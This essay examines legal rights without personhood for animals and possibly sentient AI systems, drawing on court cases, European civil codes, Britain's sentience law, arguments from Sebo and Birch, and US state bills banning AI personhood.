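The strength of an animal's rights may matter more than what the law calls the animal. Stucki (2020) observes in *Towards a Theory of Legal Animal Rights* that lawyers have focused so much on turning animals from property into persons that they have paid little attention to the rights themselves.

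She begins with what an animal could have a right to. A claim-right is easy to imagine because it depends on what other people must do, so a hen can have a claim not to be beaten without doing or understanding anything. A liberty is less straightforward. A hen has no legal duties, so she breaks no law by walking wherever she likes, but that freedom is worth nothing to her unless other people have duties not to confine or injure her.

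Stucki then distinguishes weaker and stronger rights. *Simple* rights are those a lawyer could infer from existing welfare laws, and she thinks they are "imperfect and weak legal rights at best". If a statute forbids unnecessary suffering, for example, an animal may have a right not to suffer unnecessarily, but courts usually accept ordinary farming practices as necessary. *Fundamental* rights would protect an animal's most important interests, such as staying alive, and people could override them only for much weightier reasons. This distinction does not require the animal to be a person. A legislature could write a strict rule that gives chimpanzees a strong right against being used in experiments.

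India's Supreme Court went further in 2014, in a case about *jallikattu*, a sport in which men try to hang on to a running bull. Stucki reports that the judges derived several rights for animals from the country's cruelty statute and raised them to fundamental rights by reading the statute in the light of the constitution. The state of Tamil Nadu amended the law in 2017 to allow the sport again. In 2023 five judges of the same court upheld the amendment and said they knew of no precedent for giving animals fundamental rights under the constitution. Colombia's supreme court granted habeas corpus to a captive bear in July 2017 and withdrew the order three weeks later. Strong rights that judges announce for animals evidently last only as long as later judges and legislators support them.

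The legal scholar Ethan Prall argues that rights can come before personhood. If he is correct, Steven Wise's argument for freeing chimpanzees included an unnecessary premise, that only a legal person can have a right to liberty. The interest theory of rights supports Prall. Under that theory, a law that, for a sow's own sake, requires farmers to give her room to turn around gives her a right whether or not she is a person. She might become one later if she accumulated such rights.

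This order also has a practical advantage, because a statute that grants one right can specify its limits. The judges who ruled against Happy the elephant were worried about what else would follow if she were a person. The disadvantage is that legislators have to write each right separately, whereas a new legal person gets the benefit of every existing rule about "persons", including rules that nobody thought to write for it.

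### Who may go to court

In the United States, cruelty laws are enforced mainly by public prosecutors, who have many other crimes to deal with. As a remedy, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Standing for Animals* (2000) that Congress could let animals sue in their own names, represented by humans. The Constitution limits federal courts to genuine "cases" and "controversies", but it does not require the plaintiff to be human, and companies and ships have long been parties to lawsuits. Sunstein has also argued for letting private citizens sue to enforce existing cruelty laws.

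In 2004 a federal appeals court agreed that nothing in the Constitution prevents Congress from authorising a lawsuit in an animal's name. A lawyer had sued over the US Navy's sonar in the name of all the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises. The court dismissed the case because Congress had not authorised such a suit. The Endangered Species Act, for instance, lets any "person" sue, but its definition does not include animals. Congress could carry out Sunstein's proposal by adding animals to the list of possible plaintiffs, whether or not it called them persons.

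For now, people who sue over an animal's treatment do so on the basis of their own injuries. Marc Jurnove, who often visited a game farm on Long Island, was distressed to see a chimpanzee kept apart from other primates. In 1998 an appeals court let him challenge the federal rules that allowed this, because his own distress counted as an injury. The chimpanzee had no claim of its own for its loneliness. A later decision upheld the rules.

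Oregon can punish people for neglecting animals, but the animals cannot sue them. The state's courts had gone further than most in treating animals as victims of crime. But in 2022 a state appeals court held that a horse named Justice could not sue his former owner for the cost of treating injuries caused by her neglect, even though she had already pleaded guilty to neglecting him.

### Animals that are not "things"

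Several European countries have changed the status of animals in their civil codes, the statutes that govern property, contracts and family life. Pietrzykowski calls this *dereification*, which means no longer treating animals as things. None of the codes in the table makes animals persons.

| Country | In force | Wording, in translation | A practical change | Which rules still apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
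| Austria | 1988 | "Animals are not things" | Owners can recover reasonable vets' bills above the animal's market value | Property rules, unless another provision differs |
| Germany | 1990 | "Animals are not things" | The same, and creditors generally cannot seize pets | Property rules, with any necessary adaptations |
| Switzerland | 2003 | "Animals are not things" | In a dispute over a pet, a judge awards it to whoever will look after it better | Property rules, where no special rule exists |
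| France | 2015 | "Living beings endowed with sentience" | Little that follows directly from the wording | Property rules, subject to protective laws |
| Spain | 2022 | "Living beings endowed with sentience" | A divorce court must consider a pet's welfare when deciding who keeps it | Property rules, if compatible with an animal's nature and protection |

The changes mostly benefit pets and their owners. A Swiss judge must consider a dog's welfare when a couple separ
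ates. But farmers can still own, sell and slaughter cattle in all five countries, and bullfighting remains legal in Spain.

It is also hard to show that the wording itself changed many decisions. In December 2015, a few months after the French reform, France's highest civil court heard a dispute about a dog sold with defective eyesight. The breeder offered to replace the dog, but the owner wanted the breeder to pay for treatment. The court sided with the owner and called the dog "unique and irreplaceable". The judges were applying consumer law to a sale that took place before the reform, so they might have reached the same result without the new civil code.

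Germany's most important recent case about farm animals was decided under its Animal Welfare Act, not its civil code. Hatcheries were killing about 45 million male chicks a year because the birds would never lay eggs. In 2019 the country's highest administrative court held that the hatcheries' economic interest was not by itself a "reasonable" ground for the killing under the Act. It allowed the practice to continue until an alternative was available, and parliament then banned it from 2022. An ordinary welfare statute therefore did more for farmed birds than the civil code's declaration that animals are not things. But in 2021 Germany's constitutional court declined to take a case that campaigners tried to bring in the name of piglets castrated without anaesthetic.

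### A committee in London and a monkey in Ecuador

Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which is about government policy rather than ownership, set up an Animal Sentience Committee. The committee can report on whether ministers have had "all due regard" to a policy's possible harmful effects on "the welfare of animals as sentient beings", and the responsible minister must respond to Parliament within three months. The Act covers vertebrates, and Parliament added octopuses, crabs, lobsters and their relatives after a review of the scientific evidence that they can feel.

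The Act comes close to the right to be considered that Pietrzykowski wants for non-personal subjects, but it gives no animal that right. A minister can reply that she considered the lobsters' interests and decided against them. The Act gave those interests a place in policymaking, but it did not make boiling a lobster alive a crime, because the main offence of causing unnecessary suffering still covered only vertebrates. The committee's main power is to embarrass ministers, which probably works better on subjects voters already care about.

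Ecuador's Constitutional Court went much further in January 2022. Estrellita, a woolly monkey, had lived for eighteen years in the home of a librarian, Ana Burbano. Officials seized Estrellita in 2019 because keeping a wild animal was illegal, and took her to a zoo, where she died within weeks. Burbano, who did not know Estrellita had died, asked for habeas corpus to get her back.

The court relied on Ecuador's 2008 constitution, which gives nature a right to "integral respect for its existence" (in the translation Leshem quotes). By seven votes to two, it held that this right protects individual wild animals as well as species and ecosystems. It found that taking Estrellita from the forest had violated her rights, and that officials had also violated them by moving her without considering her individual needs. The decision came too late to help her, but the court ordered the environment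 ministry to write rules for handling such animals and the ombudsman to draft a law on animal rights.

The judges called animals "subjects of rights" but insisted that this did not equate them with human beings. They also accepted that people may kill animals for food, as other predators do, so the ruling did not restrict farming or fishing. On the orthodox view, Estrellita was a person because she had rights, but on Pietrzykowski's view she could have had all the same rights as a non-personal subject. The court's reasoning fits his view better, because the judges considered what a monkey needs rather than how closely she resembles humans.

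### Flags, corpses and factory farms

Supporters and opponents of personhood bills often tell the same history, in which the law first protected a few men and then gradually everyone else. They disagree about whether embryos, animals or machines should come next. Leshem thinks this history is largely right about human beings but omits much of what English and American law has tried to protect. Lawmakers long attributed an especially high moral status to God and the country as well as to human beings. Some of that status passed to objects closely connected with them, such as relics, flags and corpses. Leshem calls such an object an *epiperson* if lawmakers treated it as mattering in its own right. People may own an epiperson if they take care of it, and may destroy it only in a dignified way.

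Her clearest example is the corpse. American courts have called relatives' interest in a body "quasi-property". Relatives may bury or cremate the body, but they cannot sell it or dispose of it however they like. Sexually abusing a corpse is a crime even if the person consented before dying, so the prohibition does not simply protect that person's wishes.

Leshem responds to the objection that these laws protect only the feelings of the living. She argues that people feel so strongly about corpses largely because they think the body, or the person who died, can be wronged. That is plausible, but it describes what lawmakers and mourners believe and does not show that a corpse has moral status. Her history shows that animal-rights lawyers did not invent intermediate legal statuses, but it is better evidence that such a status is possible than that any particular thing deserves one.

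This history also shows that legal protection can shrink. Blasphemy was a crime in nearly every American state well into the nineteenth century, and lawmakers punished it partly for the sake of God. Today's laws against damaging churches mostly protect worshippers and heritage. The US Supreme Court struck down bans on burning the flag in 1989 and 1990, and in 2006 the Senate came one vote short of proposing a constitutional amendment to allow such bans again. Republican senators supported the amendment by 52 votes to 3. Leshem finds it ironic that the American right, which often defended the special status of flags and corpses, now sponsors bills that allow no status between person and nonperson.

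Legislators have extended some protection to more species since 1873, when the legal writer Joel Bishop described cruelty as "a crime against the animal itself", but far more individual animals now live where that protection hardly applies. The number of chickens, cows, pigs and turkeys in the American food system rose from 5.2 billion in 1987 to more than 10 billion in 2022. Iowa excludes livestock from its law against mistreating animals, and a 2019 federal ban on crushing animals exempts standard farming and slaughter.

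Leshem suggests that trees, lakes, early fetuses and AI systems that feel nothing could be epipersons, with enforceable protection for their dignity and limits on what their owners may do. Pietrzykowski's category would exclude all of these, because he requires sentience. A pig has an obvious stake in how people treat it, but it is much harder to say what a lake loses when treated without dignity. Leshem acknowledges that protection has drawbacks. Treating corpses as mattering for their own sake might prevent their use in crash tests that save lives, and protecting fetuses can endanger pregnant women.

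### What Idaho and Utah leave open

Idaho's and Utah's personhood statutes do not repeal cruelty laws or stop legislators from writing new ones. Utah could still adopt Germany's wording that animals are not things, because saying that a dog is not a thing does not make it a person. Utah could also create a committee like Britain's, which would have no power to grant legal status.

Some opponents feared that the Utah bill would block legal rights for animals as well as personhood. Rise for Animals' *Utah Residents Must Act to Defend Animals and Democracy* (2024) conceded that animals may not need personhood to have rights, but claimed that the bill "plainly seeks to forestall" any recognition of those rights. The fear has some basis in the text. Utah defines legal personhood in terms of "legal rights and obligations", so a court could treat any right for an animal as part of the personhood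 that the statute forbids.

The definition's use of "and" to join rights and obligations may help animals. A non-personal subject has rights but no obligations, so it arguably falls outside the definition. But a newborn has no real obligations and is certainly a person in Utah, which suggests that the definition does not require both. Of the three readings Liebman tests, only the strictest, which denies nonhumans every incident of personhood, would completely rule out rights without personhood. Senator Kennedy evidently thought such rights were possible, since he suggested giving the Great Salt Lake rights without making it a person.

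Letting animals sue would be more difficult. Idaho put its ban in the part of its code about parties to civil lawsuits, so if a judge let a neglected horse sue through a guardian, the owner would argue that only a person can be a party. The legislature could settle this by passing a statute that allows such suits, because a later and more specific law normally prevails over an earlier one. State law also cannot prevent Congress from adopting Sunstein's proposal for federal courts.

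Legislators in both states can still grant protection without personhood, but judges have less room to do so. The Indian judges who recognized rights for bulls and the Ecuadorian judges who recognized them for a monkey were interpreting broad constitutional principles. A Utah judge who tried the same would have to explain why her ruling did not "recognize legal personhood" in an animal.

### Protection that gives way

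Critics think protection without personhood is too weak because human interests easily outweigh it, as the exemptions for farming show, and because the protected animal can seldom enforce it. Rise for Animals points out that the federal Animal Welfare Act, which covers some animals in laboratories, does not let anyone sue on behalf of an animal harmed by a violation. Gary Francione, who rejects any third category between persons and things, would say that the law always protects the interests of property this weakly.

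The complaint is accurate about most of the laws described here, but making animals persons would not necessarily remove either weakness. The Whanganui River is a person, yet the statute that made it one preserves other people's existing rights to its water. A strict rule can also protect an animal that is not a person. Since 2006 Austria has banned experiments on apes, except in the interest of the individual ape. In 2007 campaigners asked an Austrian court to appoint a guardian for a chimpanzee named Hiasl, hoping to establish that he was a person. The courts refused, but the ban already protected him from such experiments. Stony Brook University broke no law by using the chimpanzees Hercules and Leo for research, and they lacked a rule like Austria's at least as much as they lacked personhood.

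Animals can also have representatives without being legal persons. From 1992 to 2010, the Swiss canton of Zurich employed a lawyer to act for animals in cruelty prosecutions. Since 2016, Connecticut has let judges appoint advocates in cases about cats and dogs. But the Swiss example also supports the critics, because in 2010 about 70 percent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to give every canton such a lawyer, and Zurich abolished its own post soon afterwards.

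Legislators who refuse to call animals persons will probably seldom pass strict rules like Austria's for livestock farming, because both reforms threaten the industry. But anyone who tried to make cattle persons would face the same political opposition. Personhood is also no harder to take away than other legal protections. Since 2002 Germany's constitution has required the state to protect animals. The clause does not let an animal sue, but repealing it would take a two-thirds majority in both houses of parliament. If New York's judges had declared Happy a person under the common law, the state legislature could have reversed them with an ordinary statute.

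## The case for leaving the question open

Pietrzykowski would give rights to sentient creatures, but it is often unclear which creatures are sentient. A lobster may feel pain when a cook boils it, or may feel nothing. Many people expect the same doubt to arise about AI systems. The personhood bills settle all such cases in advance by excluding every nonhuman. Legislators could instead admit that they don't know, and choose rules that would be tolerable whichever answer is right.

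### A small chance of full status

People can easily confuse uncertainty about moral status with degrees of status. On Kagan's view, we could know everything about a fish and still conclude that it counts for less than a person. Someone uncertain about a future AI system may instead think that it has either full moral status or none, and that we can't tell which. So someone can hold the all-or-nothing view and still be unsure which beings have moral status.

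Suppose engineers want to run a stress test on 1,000 copies of an AI system, and there is a 1 percent chance that the copies can feel. The test will cause each copy 10 units of harm if they can feel, and will harm nobody otherwise. A milder test would cause delays that harm the company's customers by 20 units in total. The engineers could also begin with a study that would reveal whether the copies can feel, at a loss of 5 units. These numbers are invented, and no existing study could give such a definite answer.

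| Choice | Cost if the copies can feel | Cost if they cannot | Expected cost at a 1 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the original test | 10,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Run the milder test | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Do the study, then choose | 25 | 5 | 5.2 |

The expected loss is the average of the two possible losses, weighted by how likely each is. The original test would probably harm nobody, but its expected loss is five times that of the milder one. The best choice is to do the study, because it will usually show that the original test is harmless.

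Now suppose the copies certainly can feel, but their interests count only a hundredth as much as a human's. The original test would again score 100, and the milder test would again be better. But the study would waste 5 units, because the engineers would already know everything relevant. So uncertainty, unlike a low degree of status, gives us a reason to look for evidence and to stay free to act on it.

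Someone can take a small chance of moral status seriously and still decide against the uncertain being. If the chance were one in 1,000, the original test would have an expected loss of 10 and would be better than the milder test, though the study would still be worth doing. At one in 10,000, the engineers should skip the study and run the original test.

### From one in a thousand to legal personhood

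Drunk driving is wrong even though most drunk drivers get home without hurting anyone. Sebo, in *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood* (2025), uses this example to introduce an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. If an action has a non-negligible chance of harming someone who matters, we should give that chance some weight.
2. A chance of one in a thousand is not negligible.
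3. Many insects, and some future AI systems, have at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering.
4. So we should give their interests some weight when our actions affect them.

To support the second premise, Sebo notes that philosophers who think we may ignore tiny chances put the cut-off at one in 10,000 or lower. For the third, he points out that some insects respond to painkillers as humans do, and some seem to weigh avoiding harm against other things they want. Scientists also disagree about whether a silicon system could feel anything. And we may be wrong about which features matter, since having goals of one's own might be enough for moral status, even without feelings.

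The first premise is very plausible when the doubt is about facts. A hunter who sees a bush move should not fire if there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that a child is behind it. It is less clear that doubts about morality work the same way. Someone who is confident that only sentience matters may not see why she must hedge against the theory that having goals is enough for moral status. But the case for insects doesn't depend on hedging between moral theories, because whether a bee feels pain is a question of fact.

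Sebo then extends the argument to law. He considers four theories of what makes someone a legal person: belonging to the human species, being covered by a social contract, belonging to a community, and having certain capacities. Each of the last three has a strict version, which he thinks wrongly excludes infants and many other people, and a looser version that might include nonhumans. To be generous to his opponents, he gives the species theory a one-in-four chance of being right and each of the six other versions a one-in-eight chance. He also supposes that insects and AI systems have no chance of being persons on the species theory or the strict versions, and a one-in-eight chance on each looser version. Their overall chance of being legal persons is then 3 × 1/8 × 1/8, or about one in twenty. He concludes that we should treat many insects and future AI systems as at least minimal legal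 persons.

This result is hard to avoid by changing the numbers. Suppose a legislator is 90 percent sure of the species theory and divides the remaining 10 percent equally between strict and looser versions of the other theories. If she keeps Sebo's one-in-eight estimate for the looser versions, the chance is still about one in 160. To get it below one in a thousand, she would have to be more than 98 percent sure of the species theory.

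Sebo's list leaves out an important rival, Lee and George's theory of rational nature, which excludes insects without excluding infants and so avoids Sebo's main objection to the strict versions. A reader who finds the theory convincing should give it much more than a one-in-eight chance of being true, but by the same arithmetic she could ignore insects only if she were nearly certain of it.

The weaker step is from a chance of deserving personhood to personhood itself. Sebo uses the orthodox definition, on which a single right is enough to make something a person, so his "minimal person" may be no different from Pietrzykowski's non-personal subject of law. Sebo more or less accepts this. He says his preference for two categories is "lightly held", and that if the law had a third category, many insects could belong there. So his argument is a much better reason to protect insects for their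 own sake than to call them persons. He also expects it to have few immediate practical effects, though he suggests a court could one day hear the claims of billions of insects or chatbots together in a class action.

### When the numbers take over

Sebo cites an estimate that a quintillion insects are alive at any time, or about 120 million for every human being. Suppose, again with invented figures, that insects have a one-in-a-thousand chance of feeling anything, and that if they do, each counts one ten-thousandth as much as a human. The insects would then have twelve times the expected weight of the entire human population. A legislator who relied on such calculations would have to put insects first in almost every policy, from housing to farming. Opponents can reasonably say that an argument with this result contains a mistake.

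Ignoring tiny probabilities would not help, because one in a thousand is not tiny by the standards of this debate and most of the weight comes from the number of insects. Sebo also replies that rights have exceptions, so people could kill insects in something like self-defence, just as they may sometimes kill a human attacker. He adds that we are obliged to do only what we can achieve and sustain, and that if we can't treat insects as they deserve, the world is tragic, but it doesn't follow that they deserve nothing. The last point is correct, but the limit on what we can sustain is what keeps insects from dominating policy, and that limit does not come from the calculation. Sebo can accept this because his argument requires only that insects get *some* weight.

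Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, avoids these calculations. He led the review that prompted Britain to extend its sentience law to octopuses and crabs. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he argues that we usually have no good way to estimate the probability that such an animal is sentient. He thinks policymakers should instead ask whether the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore, and whether they know enough about the animal to identify what might harm it. If so, he calls the animal a *sentience candidate* and asks which precautions would be proportionate. A proportionate precaution must be acceptable in principle, reduce the risk enough, go no further than necessary, and be consistent with how we treat similar risks. Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, to make these judgements.

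A panel might decide that restaurants should stun lobsters before boiling them, because stunning costs little and would prevent terrible pain if lobsters can feel it. The same panel might refuse to ban lobster fishing. It could reach both decisions without agreeing on how likely lobsters are to feel pain, and a very large number of lobsters would not automatically settle the matter.

The drawback is that the panel still has to weigh a lobster's possible pain against a cook's convenience, and without numbers it is harder to notice members favouring their own species. Even so, Birch's method seems better suited to legislation. Legislators are unlikely ever to agree on the chance that a lobster feels pain, but they may well agree that stunning is worth the inconvenience.

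Birch's precautions don't require anyone to be a legal person, so the Idaho and Utah statutes still allow most of them. The bills that declare AI systems nonsentient are a bigger obstacle. Tony Rost, director of the organisation The Harder Problem, describes several of them in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, June 2026). A Missouri bill would make AI systems "non-sentient entities" for all purposes under state law. A state agency that wanted a precaution against AI suffering would have to explain why it was protecting something that, according to the law, cannot suffer. Birch thinks that rules for AI should anticipate future technology, because the technology may change faster than legislators can respond. Declaring all future systems nonsentient makes it harder for legislators to respond.

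### What AI researchers expect

Rost writes that 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. The figures come from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed researchers and the American public in May 2024. It asked how likely it was "that an AI system will exist in 2034 that has subjective experience", defined as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain.

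The median answer was 25 percent among researchers and 30 percent among the public, so Rost's range seems to combine the two groups. The 25 percent figure comes from only 265 of the 582 researchers who took part, partly because Dreksler and colleagues asked the others to name years instead of probabilities. The question was also about whether at least one such system would exist, not about AI systems in general. The researchers' median was 1 percent for 2024 and 70 percent for 2100.

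The researchers disagreed widely around these medians. About a quarter put the chance for 2034 at 5 percent or less, and about a quarter at 60 percent or more. Only 6 percent of those who received the invitation took part, and most AI researchers are not experts on consciousness. The survey is therefore a poor guide to whether AI will ever feel anything, but it is good evidence that people in the field don't consider the question settled. The median researcher gave only a 10 percent chance that no AI system would ever have subjective experience.

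Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, is much more certain. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems will "forever and always be non-sentient", and that a donkey would not become human by learning to speak. He is right about the donkey, but donkeys feel pain whether or not they can talk. His comparison therefore supports the claim that AI systems are not human, but it doesn't show that they will never be sentient.

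Rost does not think that 25 or 30 percent is high enough to demand precautions, though 25 percent is 250 times what Sebo's standard requires. The people in the survey were closer to Rost. The median researcher wanted to be 65 percent confident that an AI system had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration, and the public's median was 67 percent. This is awkward for Sebo, who presents his threshold as part of a framework for risk that people already accept. He could answer that they apply the framework inconsistently, since nobody waits for a 65 percent chance of a crash before condemning a drunk driver. That is fair, but he would still be asking most people to change their standard for moral consideration.

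### Expiry dates and narrower bans

Rost objects less to what the laws now forbid than to their lack of any way to correct a mistake. He counts at least nine states that have passed or considered such laws, and says that none of the laws or bills has a *sunset clause*, which makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. None provides for a review of the science either. He proposes two remedies:

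- **A ten-year sunset.** Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. With a sunset clause, the bill would still forbid AI personhood now, but legislators would have to vote again to keep the ban.
- **A scientific trigger.** If a body such as the National Academies found that the understanding of AI minds had materially changed, the legislature would have to review the ban.

With a sunset clause, a ban's supporters need a majority to renew it, whereas an ordinary ban stays in place until people who want change assemble a majority. Renewal can become routine, as it often has for the surveillance powers that Rost cites as a precedent. But even a routine renewal gives opponents a fixed date to present new evidence.

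The trigger looks weaker. A legislature cannot force its successors to take a review seriously, so a later majority could hold a short hearing and move on, or repeal the requirement. Science is also relevant to only some of the entities these laws exclude. No finding by the National Academies could show whether the Great Salt Lake should be a legal person. Rost's model is Britain's sentience committee, which deals only with animals.

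A Wisconsin bill would have barred AI systems from marrying and from having any other legal right or responsibility. An AI Frontiers commentary argues for narrower bans. It suggests that legislators worried about marriage could ban only marriages between humans and AI systems, and refuse to recognise any performed elsewhere. Those who fear that AI systems will gain too much power could bar the systems from voting, or from using bank accounts or the stock market.

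Voting shows why this approach is attractive. If AI systems could vote, a company could create a million voters by copying one system a million times. That is a strong reason to deny them the vote, and legislators can act on it without knowing whether any AI system is conscious. But it is no reason to deny a conscious system protection from suffering. Narrow bans make sense only if rights can be granted separately, so anyone who favours them has already rejected the package claim.

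A narrow ban can miss dangers its drafters did not foresee. A ban on AI systems holding bank accounts, for example, might not stop one from controlling digital currency. A broad ban on personhood has fewer such gaps, but it would not stop a system from moving money it can control in practice. AI systems also have no legal rights today, so a court or legislature would have to grant a right before anybody could misuse it. That should usually leave time for a narrower response.

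Leaving the question open also has a drawback, and Sebo and AI Frontiers disagree about whether to accept it. AI Frontiers argues that today's language models probably should not be persons, and recommends expert committees and small trials before anyone decides about more advanced systems. Sebo wants the law to give insects at least minimal recognition now. If he is right, every year of further study is another year in which farmers kill about a trillion insects with no legal duty to consider their suffering.

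### Are the bans permanent?

The Idaho, Utah and Tennessee laws are ordinary statutes, not constitutional amendments. A later legislature can repeal any of them by passing a bill through both houses and getting the governor's signature or overriding a veto. This includes Utah's law, although it purports to bind the Legislature itself. Rost's claim that every one of these laws closes the question of AI personhood "permanently" is therefore false if taken literally.

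For now, though, the bans do bind the courts. Even with overwhelming evidence that a machine could suffer, a judge in Idaho could not declare it a person. AI Frontiers describes this as the laws' main effect. But winning personhood for a nonhuman in court was already difficult, as the chimpanzee and elephant cases show. The bans leave legislators as free to decide as they were before.

Other effects make change harder without preventing it. Reformers must now persuade legislators to repeal a law, whereas without it they might have needed to persuade only a court. A committee chair can stop a repeal bill without a vote, and many politicians will not want to appear to equate machines with people. AI systems and chimpanzees also cannot vote against them. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a report on bills in twelve states, warns that the laws set a precedent that could make these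 questions "hard to revisit". That is plausible, but the oldest of the laws dates only from 2022, so there is little experience of trying to change one.

Rost draws a comparison with 1996, when Congress told the federal Centers for Disease Control not to use its money to "advocate or promote gun control". This did not ban research on gun violence, but Rost reports that funding for it fell by 96 percent and stayed low for 24 years. He fears that officials will similarly treat the inner lives of AI systems as settled. He acknowledges that the mechanism differs, and the difference is large. Congress attached its restriction to the agency's budget, whereas the personhood laws do not restrict research funding. His fear is more reasonable about bills that declare AI nonsentient, because an official could mistake such a declaration for a scientific finding.

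### The case for deciding now

According to AI Frontiers, the bans have little immediate effect, since no AI system has rights to lose. Defenders can say this makes the bans almost harmless today, but it also means they achieve little. And supporters who think a ban does no harm because a later legislature can repeal it have no obvious reason to oppose a sunset clause.

The bills' supporters have a better argument about timing. In 2026 hardly anyone has a stake in AI personhood, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports virtually no organised opposition to the bills. In ten years, companies may want their systems to own assets, and people who love their AI companions may want to marry them. Legislators who draw a line now can consider the principle before those groups start to lobby. This is also the strongest objection to Rost's sunset clause, which might reopen the question when lobbying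 is most intense.

But a company that ran millions of AI systems would also have a strong financial reason to oppose any rule that protected them, as livestock farmers have had with animals. If the systems turned out to be sentient, an early ban on AI personhood would already favour the company. Acting early therefore makes most sense for rules that legislators have good reason to pass whether or not AI is conscious, such as a ban on AI voting. It makes much less sense for a declaration that no machine will ever feel pain.

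## Do in-between statuses endanger human equality or accountability?

Many people would oppose personhood for animals and machines even if scientists settled every question about sentience, because they fear the practical effects. One fear is that if the law gives nonhumans some of a person's rights, human rights will lose value and some human beings may end up with a lower status. Another is that a company could make its software a legal person and then blame the software for the harm it does. Either fear could lead someone to want an all-or-nothing rule in law, even if she thinks moral status comes in degrees.

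### Partial persons in American law

Giving rights to nonhumans doesn't weaken the rights people already have. A woman's right not to be assaulted protects her just as well after a river gains a right to flow. So Tammy Nichols's warning about "devaluing" rights is more plausible as a fear about categories. Once the law has a status between person and thing, a hostile majority can assign it to people it dislikes, and American law once had such statuses for human beings.

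One of those people was Amy, the enslaved woman whom a jury in Virginia convicted of stealing a letter from the mail. In *United States v. Amy* (Circuit Court, D. Virginia), John Howard, the lawyer for her owner, Samuel Hairston, argued that a slave was a thing and not a legal person. The postal statute punished some offences with fines and others, including Amy's, with prison. Howard said a slave had no property to pay a fine with and no liberty for a prison to take away. He also argued that if Amy had a right to a jury of her equals, the jurors would have to be slaves, and that Congress would have to free her before it could impose on her "the responsibilities of a legal person".

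Howard was protecting the property of his client, Hairston. Prison would deprive Hairston of Amy's labour for at least two years, and he might never get her back, so Howard suggested that Virginia should have her whipped instead. The prosecutor asked the judges to look at her, since she was plainly a human being. Chief Justice Taney held that she was a person, mainly because the Constitution uses that word for slaves. He added that if the statute did not cover slaves, anyone could train one to rob the mails and go unpunished, because the slave could not testify against him.

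Both sides of today's debate can cite Amy's case. Defenders of an all-or-nothing rule can say that Taney made her a partial person, with a person's duties but not a person's rights. Their opponents can answer that the all-or-nothing argument came from her owner's lawyer, Howard, who insisted that someone without those rights could not have those duties. Neither argument would have freed her. Taney upheld her punishment as a person and Howard wanted her whipped as a thing, but both accepted that Hairston owned her. The case is a reason to ban the ownership of human beings, whatever their legal status.

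Taney also relied on the clause of the Constitution that counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when dividing seats in the House of Representatives among the states. The clause gave enslaved people no rights, but it gave slaveholding states more seats than they would have had if only free people counted. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, a news report on the AI bills, wrongly describes it as giving personhood rights to three out of every five slaves. The clause is an example of a partial status that existed entirely for somebody else's benefit, which is also what people fear about personhood for AI.

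Married women had a different kind of partial status. Under coverture, a wife generally could not make contracts or sue in her own name, and her husband controlled her earnings. American states dismantled these rules one right at a time. New York let wives keep their own property in 1848 and their own earnings in 1860, but women could not vote there until 1917. Advocates of a single right for elephants can point out that reformers accepted property rights even though the vote was not yet available. Defenders of granting all rights together can reply that New York took nearly seventy years to get from property rights to the vote, and that no human being should have to win basic rights one by one.

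Katherine Forrest, a lawyer who works on AI, told SAN that in early America only certain property-owning white men had "the full array of rights". In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, she argues that American law has never had a single definition of a person. This history supports a rule that every human has the same basic rights. That rule would have protected both Amy and the wives of New York, and a legislature could adopt it while giving dogs or rivers a status of their own.

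Corporations provide some evidence that nonhuman persons and human equality can coexist. SAN traces their protection under the Fourteenth Amendment to a railroad case of 1886. Since then corporations have gained many more rights, and so have women and Black Americans. Corporations have, however, used an amendment written to protect formerly enslaved people as a defence against regulation. Anyone who considers that harm a reason to deny personhood to a lake should also object to the exception for corporations.

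The business scholars Terjesen and Ryall (2026) raise a different worry about equality in *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood*, an essay for The Epoch Times. They point out that displaced and stateless people still lack the full benefits of personhood, and call it "a profound misallocation of moral and legal energy" to recognise machines first. Legislators' time is limited, but they also spend it on bills that ban AI personhood. A stateless woman needs a government willing to admit and protect her, and a government can do that whatever legal status it gives AI.

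Terjesen and Ryall also say that personhood would be diluted if it covered systems that cannot suffer or deliberate. They base personhood on moral responsibility, and moral responsibility on Aristotle's *nous*, the ability to grasp universal concepts such as justice. That test would exclude newborn babies if applied to individuals, and corporations pass it only because humans act through them. The essay ends by praising laws that protect all persons and only persons, but its criterion does not cover everyone Terjesen and Ryall want to protect.

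### Does a sharp line make people kinder to one another?

People often insult an ethnic group by comparing its members to apes or vermin, and the insult depends on ranking animals low. In *An integrated psychology of (animalistic) dehumanization requires a focus on human-animal relations*, the psychologists Hodson and Dhont (2023) therefore argue that researchers who study such insults should also study attitudes to animals. Hodson and Kimberly Costello had earlier proposed the *interspecies model of prejudice*, which predicts that people who see a wide gap between humans and animals will more easily see other humans as animal-like. If the model is correct, rights for animals may make people less likely to dehumanize one another, contrary to the fear that such rights will degrade human beings.

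The main early test, *Exploring the roots of dehumanization* (Costello and Hodson, 2010), first measured people's beliefs. Those who saw animals and humans as relatively similar tended to attribute more human qualities to immigrants, and people who attributed more human qualities to immigrants had more favourable attitudes to them. In the experiment that followed, participants saw immigrants as more human after reading that animals are like humans, but not after reading that humans are like animals.

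The direction of the comparison also mattered in the studies reported in *When closing the human animal divide expands Moral concern* (Bastian and Loughnan, 2012). Comparing animals to humans increased moral concern for animals, while comparing humans to animals did not. This gives some support to people who dislike the argument from marginal cases, which compares some human beings to animals. A lawyer takes less risk by saying that an elephant grieves as we do than by saying that a disabled man reasons no better than an elephant.

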